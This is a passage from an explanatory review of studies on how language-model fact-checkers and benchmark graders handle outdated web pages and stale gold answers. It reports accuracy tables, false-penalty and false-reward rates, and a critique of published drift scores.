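Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether models can pick the current answer when they also have an outdated one. They gave each model today's date and the date of every passage, and told it to use the most up-to-date information and to reply "Unsure" if in doubt. A correct answer scored 1, "Unsure" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so the overall score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

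Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0 when given one passage with the current answer and six that were only on a similar topic. Replacing one of the six with an outdated passage lowered the score to 63.9. Correct answers fell from 92.6% to 79.8%, and wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. The similar-topic passages had little effect on the score, which was 89.1 with only one of them.

The order of the passages also affected the scores. The next table shows the scores when each model received only two passages, one current and one outdated. GPT-4o answered a smaller set of 1,000 questions.

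| | Newer passage first | Older passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 |

The Llama models did better with the newer passage first, and the other two did better with it last. The effect of order can also depend on what else is in the prompt. When five more passages on similar topics were included, order made almost no difference for GPT-4o, but the gap for Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 24 points.

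If checkers are as sensitive as this, two graders could reach different verdicts from the same pages because the pages were listed in a different order. The one direct test among fact-checkers suggests a smaller effect. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a checker was right 65.0% of the time with its evidence in one order and 61.0% in another. Changing the order corrected one wrong verdict and made five correct ones wrong. But that test wasn't specifically about outdated evidence.

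When Llama 3.1 70B was given one outdated passage and one unrelated passage, but no current one, it rarely expressed uncertainty and gave a wrong answer 83% of the time. With no passages, it was wrong 29% of the time and usually replied "Unsure". A checker given an outdated passage and no current one would probably pass the stale claim, just as it would with an old copy of Wikipedia.

In a part of the study closer to what a checker does, the researchers showed a model a question, the passages and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was the most current one the passages supported. Even with both versions available, Qwen 2.5 7B recognized only 41% of outdated answers as outdated and Llama 3.1 8B recognized 59%, so as checkers they would have passed many outdated claims.

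These models are all from 2024, and newer ones are less affected by outdated pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that adding such pages lowered the accuracy of three recent models by only six to eight percentage points.

Hu and colleagues also criticize earlier tests, including HoH. Nearly all the misleading documents in those tests are older than the correct one, so a model can get the right answer just by choosing the newest document. The 2024 models' poor results are more striking given how simple this rule is. But the rule is less reliable on the live web. A publisher may put a new date on an old article, or a newer page may answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world.

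### Disagreements that aren't about dates

A checker has to recognize that two pages disagree because something changed before it can prefer the newer one. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied this with real search results. They took 458 queries from existing datasets, most with up to ten Google results. For each result, they extracted the passage most relevant to the query and included the publication date if available. Two annotators independently decided whether and why the sources disagreed, then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

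| Relationship between the sources | Queries | What a good answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest information, and optionally mention older figures |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

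For example, for a query about how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage, different pages gave 35, 37 and 38. The annotators classed this as a conflict due to outdated information.

Conflicts due to outdated information made up 14% of the dataset, or 62 queries, but Cattan and colleagues note that they chose the queries to cover different kinds of conflict, so the share in ordinary searches could be very different. The dataset suggests that search often returns consistent results. It includes 136 queries from two collections about how answers change over time, and at most 62 of these, or 46%, led to a conflict due to outdated information. However, some of the 136 have answers that never change.

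The models often misjudged the reason for a disagreement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right class for 65.3% of queries when given definitions and examples of the five classes. A grader that makes the same kind of mistake could reach a wrong verdict. If two studies disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the newer one hasn't necessarily replaced the older one, so a grader that always favors the newest page could reject a reasonable claim based on the older study. A grader could also accept an outdated claim about a chief executive if it treats every disagreement as a matter of opinion.

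### When the model hedges

Cattan and colleagues also asked models to answer the queries, and used another model to judge whether each answer handled the conflict appropriately. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode handled it appropriately for 74.2% of the queries in the combined outdated-information and misinformation classes. Telling it the correct class raised this only to 80.3%, a gain of about four queries, so recognizing that a source is outdated evidently wasn't the only difficulty. The same hint raised the figure for conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 87.9%.

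Hedging was another difficulty. The researchers examined 40 poor answers and found that the model often expressed uncertainty or listed several possible answers when sources were outdated or did not conflict. Many poor answers may still have contained the right information. Across all queries with a single correct answer, the model included that answer 90.8% of the time.

A person can still find the current figure in a hedged answer, but a grader has to turn an inconclusive verdict into a score, and the result depends on its scoring rule. VeriScore counts inconclusive evidence as unsupported. If its checker can't decide between pages naming Alice and Bob, both claims fail, and Bob, the current answer, gets a false penalty. A rule that fails only contradicted claims might pass both if the checker doesn't mark either as contradicted, which would give the outdated claim about Alice a false reward.

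Hedging also causes problems in the answers being graded. One query in the study is about how many people have been on the International Space Station. A good answer gives 279 as of March 2024, and adds that older sources give 258 as of May 2022 and 244 as of September 2021. A poor answer omits 279, giving 258 as of May 2022 and saying that other sources state "over 260".

Suppose a grader scores only the visitor totals in these answers. The search results include both old and new pages, so every total has a page that supports it. Under the support rule, both answers score 100%, even though only one gives the user the latest figure. Now suppose the grader drops the dates when it extracts the claims, and its checker uses only the newest page. In the good answer, 279 passes but 258 and 244 fail, so it scores 33%. In the poor answer, 258 fails but "over 260" passes, because 279 is over 260,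 so it scores 50%. The grader ranks the poor answer above the good one, even though its checker correctly picked the newest page.

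## Can a language model checker tell which page is current?

A checker given pages from different dates has to find the one with the current value, use that value over any it learned in training, and ignore pages that are outdated or off topic. Several research groups tested parts of this task in 2026, but none ran a complete factuality grader on another model's answers, so the error rates they measured apply to graders only indirectly.

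### Checking a claim with web search

Walters and colleagues came closest to testing grading, because many of their prompts asked a model whether a claim was accurate. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts concern drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior executives (13) and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens (8).

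Each claim check had a current version and a stale one. For example, "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" was current, and the same sentence with Manchester City was stale. Every prompt gave the date, and the model had to end its response with one of a fixed set of verdicts, including one for claims it couldn't verify.

The researchers ran the prompts in two settings. In the live run, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, used its own web search. In the frozen run, Luna and five open models (one of them with reasoning both on and off) received the same ten saved search results for each fact. The results always included a page with the correct value, which the researchers added if the search had missed it. The models could open pages or answer from the titles and snippets alone.

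Luna made the PayPal error, endorsing a former chief executive, in the live run. It searched once, got 18 results, and opened none of them. A grader that made the same error would reward a wrong answer.

Such errors were rare in the live run. Luna's verdicts were correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% without search. In the frozen run, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. The table also shows how often each model answered without opening a page.

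| Model (frozen run) | Claim checks without search | Claim checks with search | Searches with no page opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning on | 47.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning off | 45.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% |

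Guessing would score about 50%, so the models had almost no information about these changes without search. With search, the four models that usually opened pages scored higher than the three that usually didn't.

The frozen run was easier than real grading in one respect, because models judged each stale claim using the evidence they had gathered for the matching current claim, so an outdated name in the claim couldn't lead the search to old pages. The percentages also leave out "cannot verify" replies, which a grader would have to score.

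In some prompts, the model had to find the false line in a short fact sheet where one line was stale and the rest were true. Checkers that compare a whole answer with the evidence at once, such as Chen and colleagues', have a similar task. GLM-5.3-Flash missed the stale line in only 1.9% of sheets, but gpt-oss-20b missed it in 22.4%, although it judged 92.4% of single claims correctly. Splitting an answer into atomic claims may therefore help weaker checkers notice a changed fact. When the researchers repeated the full prompt after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed sheets.

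### Snippets and full pages

Across all models and prompt types in the frozen run, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. This matters for graders like VeriScore, whose checker can't open pages.

The comparison doesn't prove that opening pages prevents stale answers. The models that rarely opened pages may have been worse at the task, and Luna did very well in the live run even though it opened no page in 53.6% of searches. But Luna's own search tool returned 23 results at a time, so it had more snippets to compare.

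The link was strongest in sports, where 20.2% of the open models' answers from snippets alone were stale, compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) when the model cited an opened page. A likely reason is that the snippets disagreed. At least one snippet named the current club for 72% of the athletes, and at least one named the old club for 70%. For drug labels, the snippets contained the current information for only 8% of the facts, so a checker without access to the full page would usually find no support for a correct claim.

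A second experiment gives better evidence, because Walters and colleagues controlled whether the model saw the right page. They used 50 claims that each named an athlete's former club. With reasoning off, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the page among the search results, each time without opening any page. When the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, it endorsed none. The number for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

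The smallest model, qwen3-8b, improved less, from endorsing 16 of 49 stale claims to endorsing 8 of 49. Without any evidence, it had endorsed only 1 of 50, so even the correct page led it to endorse more. It may have endorsed so few without evidence because it responded that it couldn't verify them.

All 50 claims in this experiment were stale, so a model that rejected every claim would have had a perfect score. The results show that most of these models can use a current page when they have it. The prompt contained only one page, so the experiment did not test whether they can pick out the current page from older ones.

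Using several models as checkers might not remove the remaining errors, because the models tended to fail on the same facts. On questions about sports, finance, executives and chemicals, models in the frozen run gave a stale answer 12.9% of the time when Luna had given a stale answer to the same question in the live run, compared with 5.0% when Luna had answered correctly. On drug labels and deaths, none of Luna's stale answers recurred in the frozen run.

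### When the old value wins anyway

Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to find out why a model with the current page in its prompt can still give the old answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert its internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. This ranking roughly shows which answer is ahead before the model produces one.

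Each prompt contained a question about which club an athlete plays for and a fact sheet that listed the athlete's old club. Half of the prompts also included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the sheet listed Newcastle United and the page listed Barcelona. Adding the page raised qwen3-8b's score for Barcelona and lowered its score for Newcastle, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

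When the models answered correctly, the new club typically moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club was typically ahead for some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. In all three models, the page strengthened the new club even when the model failed, but it weakened the old club much less than when the model succeeded. The models had evidently picked up the new information, but too weakly for it to displace the old.

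A checker may face a similar problem, since a stale claim puts the old value in its prompt too. But the experiment observed the scores without altering them, so it can't show what caused the failures. It also covered only athletes' clubs, and in a third to a half of replies, the ranking method didn't track the word the model wrote.

Memory can also make a checker reject a current claim. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. They kept the claims that the models had judged false from memory, then supplied correct evidence. Phi-4 still rejected 75.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.6%, GPT-4o-mini 44.0% and Llama3-8B 2.7%. A grader that made these errors would penalize true claims.

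Llama3-8B's low figure isn't a sign of good judgment. On a separate set of claims, it kept a correct verdict only about 30% of the time when given altered evidence that contradicted it. When its verdict was wrong, accurate evidence led it to correct the verdict only about a third of the time. On these claims, misleading text changed its verdict far more often than accurate text did. The newest of the seven models tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

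### Why the newest page can be wrong

A checker that reads every page carefully still needs a way to choose between them. The simplest rule is to trust the newest page. That is enough to score well on HoH and a similar benchmark called LongSeal, but it can fail on real search results.

Suppose a checker is verifying who runs Company X in December 2025, and its search returns the March 2025 announcement about Bob and one other page. The table shows what happens if the checker always follows the newest page.

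| The other page | Newest page names | "Bob is the CEO" | "Alice is the CEO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2023 interview with Alice | Bob | Passes | Fails |
| The same interview, reposted with a November 2025 date | Alice | Fails | Passes |
| A November 2025 article about Carol, head of the company's Japanese branch | Carol | Fails | Fails |

The rule gives the right verdicts in the first case. The reposted interview leads to a false penalty for Bob and a false reward for Alice, just as an old Wikipedia copy would. The article about Carol is current and accurate, but a checker that overlooks the word "Japanese" will treat it as an update and reject the correct claim.

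Hu and colleagues built the benchmark TREKBENCH-CTRL to include cases like these. Its 144 questions about fast-changing facts come from three existing datasets. Each question has a fixed set of documents that includes the correct page and, on average, 14 to 20 misleading ones, called distractors.

One question is about the record for most Album of the Year awards. Before February 2024, the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four wins each, so an older page reporting the tie is an outdated distractor. A 2026 page about Taylor Swift having the most wins of any artist is a relevance distractor, because it answers a slightly different question. The researchers favored relevance distractors that were newer than the correct page.

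The other two kinds are artificial. For republication distractors, the researchers gave old pages new dates without changing their content, as a site might do to attract clicks. For fabrication distractors, they had a language model edit the correct page to support a false answer, such as that an engineer named John Hanes holds the record with six wins.

### How much the harder distractors matter

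The researchers tested three models, all with reasoning on and without web access. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated distractors | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated and relevance distractors | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
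| With all four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini lost 6.3 points with outdated distractors alone and 36.8 points in the hardest setting. The number of distractors was similar across settings, so the difference comes mainly from the type of distractor.

The third row is the most relevant to ordinary web search because its distractors are all real pages, but the evidence there is weaker. Adding relevance distractors lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7), but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by only about 2. Scores fell most with the artificial pages, which made up as many as half of the distractors. Since the researchers always added republished and fabricated pages together, the results don't show how much harm republished news does by itself.

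Hu and colleagues also swapped the labels on documents while leaving the text unchanged. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped dates between the correct pages and outdated ones, and by 23.6 points when they swapped domain names between the correct pages and artificial ones. They conclude that models judge evidence largely by its labels.

The date result is less surprising given that the prompt told the models to use document dates to decide which value was the latest. The domain result depends on how obvious the clue was. The artificial pages came from invented sites with names like "totally-real-news.info", so the swap attached such a name to the correct page. Most outdated pages are on respectable sites, whose names contain no such clue. For example, the old article behind Luna's PayPal error was on PayPal's own website.

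The researchers then tried three ways to help the models, and a filter worked best. The model first judged all the documents in a single pass and listed those that were relevant, valid for the date in question and trustworthy. It then answered using only those documents.

| Distractors | GPT-5.4-mini | With filter | Qwen3.8-27B | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
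| Outdated and relevance | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| All four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

The filter recovered much of the loss from artificial pages but did little or nothing for real ones, which are the usual problem in grading. Two of the paper's tables give different filtering scores for GLM-4.7-Flash, so it's unclear whether that model benefited. Sorting the documents by relevance and date generally didn't help, presumably because republished pages look both relevant and new. Having the model extract a candidate answer from every document and compare the candidates didn't generally help either.

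A checker might do better than these scores suggest. Models in the benchmark must work out an answer, whereas a checker starts with a proposed one. Many of the questions also require several steps of reasoning, which makes them much harder than an atomic claim about who runs a company. Of the 144 questions, 64 come from a dataset that its makers revised until leading models failed. Even with only the correct pages, GPT-5.4-mini missed 29% of the questions.

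The researchers left larger models out of TREKBENCH-CTRL because of the cost, but they examined the errors that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made with live search. They set aside cases where the reference answer or its grading was at fault, then reran each remaining question with the correct pages, first alone and then among the other search results. GPT-5.4 failed at least one rerun for 89% of its errors, and Gemini did so for all of its errors. Failure to find the right evidence contributed to only 28% of GPT-5.4's errors and 23% of Gemini's. Stronger models therefore also have trouble using the evidence they find, at least on hard questions.

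### Knowing when a document stopped being true

A page's date shows when someone wrote it, not how long its contents stayed true. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether models can work this out, using 50 cases in which official sources show when an earlier recommendation or rule stopped applying. For each case, it gave each model the same old document twice, once with a question date when the document was still valid and once with a later date.

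Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also included the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Both models could apply a stated end date but rarely inferred that guidance had expired when none was given. This is a problem for graders because a web page about a company's chief executive can't include the date that person will leave.

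Telling a model to follow the evidence can make the problem worse. Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without them. With a neutral prompt, the documents overturned 37% of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a prompt to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Graders tell their checkers to judge claims by the evidence, which has much the same effect. A newer model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document, apparently with the same instruction.

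GPT-5.5 did much better when it had both the old and new documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models using 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Each model was asked to review an answer that cited one document as the current standard on a given date. It saw both documents' titles, dates and summaries, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other.

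| Answer cites | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replaced standard (correctly flagged as outdated) | 46 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| The same standard, on a date before its replacement (wrongly flagged) | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| A standard that a newer one amended but didn't replace (wrongly flagged) | 8 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

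The second row shows that these models compared the dates instead of objecting to every old document. In a pilot, an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, objected to almost everything. It caught 42 of 48 replaced standards, which would have made it look like a good checker in a test that used only stale claims, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that were correct for their date.

The third row also tests the newest-page rule, because the newer document in each pair doesn't invalidate the older one. The models usually got this right, and all their mistakes involved pairs with nearly identical titles. Title similarity also affected how many replaced standards they caught. When the replacement had a different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 and Gemma 4 only 2 of 15.

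Shah and colleagues then added to the prompt a line from a list of replacements. In 24 cases, the list omitted the replacement, so the line wrongly described the old standard as "in force". Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these cases from the documents alone but caught only 1 with the line added. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and it lost nearly as much when the line was reduced to the true statement that no replacement was recorded. With a warning that the list was incomplete, both models recovered almost completely, but they again wrongly flagged some amended standards.

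In this test, each model had only two documents to compare, both with accurate dates. A checker using live search has more pages to compare, many without a usable date.

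## How often are correct, current answers marked wrong?

For most of the checker tests above, researchers picked facts because they had changed. The error rate in practice also depends on how many questions concern such facts. The best measurements come from question-answering benchmarks, where a grader compares a short answer with a stored gold answer instead of with retrieved text. An outdated gold answer causes the same two errors as an outdated page.

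### Five ageing benchmarks

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) audited five benchmarks still in wide use. One of them, SelfAware, includes a question asking for the world's most populous country. The gold answer is China, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

In the audit, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a verifiable answer that can change. Then, on 18 and 19 July 2025, an automated pipeline searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answer to each. Finally, a language model compared the gold answer, the current answer and the answers of eight tested models: GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

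For question i, let yᵢ be the gold answer, yᵢ* the current answer and ŷᵢ the tested model's answer. With N time-sensitive questions, and 1[…] equal to 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the two main measures are

Dataset Drift Score = (1 / N) × Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1 / N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ].

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of gold answers that are outdated, and the Evaluation Misleading Rate is the rate of false penalties. Both cover only time-sensitive questions, which are a minority of each benchmark. The last column of the table gives outdated gold answers as a share of all questions.

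| Benchmark | All questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 251 | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 450 | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 798 | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 160 | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 276 | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The false-penalty rates ranged from 7.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ to 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Jiang and colleagues don't report false rewards, but we can calculate them from their accuracy figures. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 295 times and was falsely penalized for 192 of them, so the other 103 matched both the current and gold answers. It matched the gold answer 191 times in all, so the remaining 88 matched only the gold answer and were falsely rewarded. The next table shows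 the same calculation for the other benchmarks.

| GPT-4o-mini | Matches both | Current answer only (false penalty) | Gold answer only (false reward) | False penalties, share of time-sensitive | False penalties, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80 | 50 | 31 | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| BoolQ | 273 | 77 | 57 | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions | 103 | 192 | 88 | 24.1% | 2.5% |
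| TruthfulQA | 45 | 37 | 12 | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware | 50 | 61 | 20 | 22.1% | 2.5% |

When GPT-4o-mini gave a correct, current answer to a time-sensitive question, the benchmark marked it wrong at rates ranging from 22% on BoolQ to 65% on Natural Questions. These false penalties lowered its score across all questions by at most 4.5 percentage points.

The errors can also change how models compare. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched 70.0% of the gold answers and Ministral-8B matched 54.7%. Against the current answers, they scored about the same, at 57.6% and 59.6%. Llama's lead came mostly from stale answers that matched outdated gold answers. Across all of BoolQ, the outdated gold answers shift the gap between the two models by about 2.4 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

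### Two drift scores that don't add up

The published drift scores for Natural Questions and BoolQ conflict with the other results in the paper. A drift score of 24.2% means that 193 gold answers in Natural Questions were outdated. GPT-4o-mini would then have given the current answer to 192 of those 193 questions, although it got only 37% of the time-sensitive questions right overall. A more plausible minimum, based on the table above, is 280 outdated answers, or 35% of the questions. On each of those 280 questions, the model matched either the gold answer or the current answer but not both, so the two must differ.

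The published BoolQ score of 64% is too high. GPT-4o-mini matched both answers on 273 of the 450 questions, so those gold answers can't be outdated, which leaves at most 177 (39%) that could be. The same reasoning as for Natural Questions gives a minimum of 30%. The published scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions may be copying errors, since both are identical to two decimal places to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same benchmarks. The other three scores fit the accuracy figures to within about a point.

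With these corrections, between 4.1% and 5.4% of all BoolQ questions have outdated gold answers, and at least 3.6% of Natural Questions do. The corrections also weaken Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that older benchmarks are more outdated, for which they cite BoolQ's high score and SelfAware's low one. Without the 64% figure, there is little sign of this pattern, since TriviaQA from 2017 and TruthfulQA from 2022 both score about 37%. SelfAware's release date is also misleading, because many of its questions come from older datasets.

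If facts change at a constant rate, as assumed earlier for Wikipedia copies, TriviaQA's score implies that about 6% of its changeable facts change each year, and TruthfulQA's score implies about 14%. Both rates are below the 20% used in the earlier example.

### How far to trust the audit

Human reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and accepted 89.5%. The wrong ones usually make a correct gold answer look outdated, which inflates the drift scores. They also inflate the false-reward rate, because a model that gives the correct answer then appears to match only the gold answer. GPT-4o-mini's false-reward rate was 7% to 13% on time-sensitive questions, so retrieval errors could explain much of it.

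Pipeline errors are less likely to distort the false-penalty rates, because the tested model would have to make the same mistake. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which had the highest average rates, also extracted the "current" answers from the search results. An error in what either model had learned could influence an extracted answer and recur when the same model was tested. Jiang and colleagues attribute the high rates to newer models' more recent knowledge, which is probably part of the explanation.

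The retrieved answers can be out of date too. The model that judged whether a search had found enough was prompted to accept information that wasn't the most recent, and to reject it as outdated only if it was more than ten years old. If the pipeline accepted an old page that agreed with the gold answer, the audit would have missed any later change to the answer.

Some of the questions probably don't belong in the audit. In a check of 150 questions, Qwen2.5-14B flagged every time-sensitive one, but the reported scores imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged had answers that don't change.

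The eight models were released between July 2023 and September 2024, and the audit left out larger models and reasoning models. A current model with web search would probably give up-to-date answers more often, so its false-penalty rate on these benchmarks should be higher, though it can't exceed the share of gold answers that are outdated.

One of the paper's reviewers multiplied the drift scores by the share of time-sensitive questions and noted that, in three of the five benchmarks, less than 3.2% of all examples were affected. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the bias, because outdated answers can only affect time-sensitive questions. The reviewer's percentage is useful for estimating how much a benchmark's overall score could change, and the original drift scores are useful for estimating the effect when most questions are about current events.

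The reviewers also objected that language models carried out every step with limited human checking, and that the paper offered no remedy. Jiang and colleagues replied that finding current answers to the 798 time-sensitive Natural Questions cost $49.53, so price is not a major obstacle to updating a benchmark like this one.

### When the question comes with an old passage

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The results above are for the questions alone. Jiang and colleagues also ran the test with the passages included, and measured the Temporal Alignment Gap:

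share of answers that match the current answer − share that match the gold answer.

An answer that matches both adds equally to each share, so the gap is false penalties minus false rewards. A negative gap means that grading against the gold answers marked more stale answers right than current answers wrong.

| Model | Gap without passage | Gap with passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 points | −14.9 points |
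| Ministral-8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.7 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |

For seven of the eight models, the passage moved answers towards the outdated gold answer. The answers of Llama-2-7B, the oldest model, barely changed. BoolQ tests reading and the passage supports the gold answer, so the shift isn't a reading failure. Outdated documents had a similar effect in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

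Some of these "outdated" answers may never have been right. To show how passages mislead models, Jiang and colleagues gave their reviewers the example of a question about whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The gold answer is yes, while the current answer is that viewers can watch free with adverts. But the passage describes a paid version "without adverts", which suggests that a free version with adverts already existed at the time.

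### Newer benchmarks and faster facts

Benchmarks designed for changing facts go out of date too. Hu and colleagues analyzed GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on their 144 questions and set aside those caused by faulty reference answers. Evolving knowledge accounted for 86% of these annotation errors, including 76% where the answer had changed and 10% where the page given as evidence no longer supported the answer.

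Those percentages are shares of annotation errors, not of questions, so they don't give a false-penalty rate. The rest of the paper allows a rough upper limit. The two models' accuracies imply 94 wrong answers in total, and the published significance tests are consistent with Hu and colleagues tracing 44 of them to the models or their searches. Up to 50 may therefore have had another explanation, such as an outdated reference answer, a grading mistake or a failure that didn't recur. However, the paper also describes 94 cases as system-related, which would leave none with another explanation, so the real number is unclear.

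For some of these questions, which come from FreshQA, the grading prompt tells the judge to treat the reference answers as the target and not to replace them with newer facts. This guarantees that a correct, current answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is outdated. The prompt for the tested model partly compensates by asking for the answer as of a particular year, and as of the end of that year if the exact date matters. But a reference answer written in mid-2025 may be wrong for the end of 2025.

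Gold answers last even less time in finance. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores each question with a small program that looks up the answer in a financial database, and reruns the programs every day. Over three consecutive days, 70% of the gold answers changed. Even with small numerical differences allowed, most saved gold answers were wrong within a day. This is an extreme case because the benchmark excludes values that never change.

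### When newer evidence overturns a label

Newer evidence can also contradict the verdicts stored in fact-checking datasets. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, tested a fact-checking system that retrieves dated evidence from the web. They gave this evidence to three open models and looked for claims on which all three agreed with each other but not with the dataset. They call these cases "evidence chronological mismatches".

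| Dataset | Claims | Mismatches | Labeled true | Labeled false | Labeled unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 500 | 57 (11.4%) | 23 | 27 | 7 |
| CoverBench | 733 | 73 (10.0%) | 19 | 54 | none |
| FACTors | 5,000 | 245 (4.9%) | 49 | 196 | none |

The method only detects disagreement, although the name suggests that the facts or the evidence had changed over time. In one mismatch, a Japanese footballer's height is 1.72 meters in the dataset and 1.73 meters on the web. In another, the search for a rumor about organ theft in Mexico returned a report on Donald Trump's Covid diagnosis. All three models reasonably answered "unverifiable", but the dataset's label was "false", so the case counted as a mismatch. The CoverBench count is also uncertain, since an appendix gives 245 unanimous disagreements in that dataset instead of 73.

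The clearest problem is the paper's main example, the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks are not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it true. According to the newer evidence, from 2021, the Surgeon General discouraged the public from buying and wearing masks in February and March 2020, and officials later reversed this advice, explaining that they had wanted to save masks for health workers. All three models labeled the claim false.

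But the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said, and a later reversal can't change that. The new evidence confirms that the early statements discouraged masks. Discouraging masks is arguably not the same as calling them ineffective, but in that case the evidence would be inconclusive rather than contradictory, and its date would be irrelevant. If the models' verdict replaced the dataset's label, an answer that correctly reported the statement would be marked wrong because of evidence newer than the claim.

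A similar problem arose with a claim from October 2020 that Joe and Jill Biden's income had recently increased. The search returned figures for several years, including a 7% rise in 2023. Two of the three models judged the claim correct, and one of them cited the 2023 rise as confirmation. Their verdict matched the dataset's label, but a rise in 2023 can't support a claim made three years earlier.

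Eldifrawi and colleagues had three people compare the old and new evidence for 100 randomly chosen mismatches, without telling them which was which. The majority almost always preferred the same evidence as the models. However, the instructions listed recency as a criterion and asked for a verdict based only on the preferred evidence. Someone who followed these instructions on the mask claim could easily have repeated the models' mistake.

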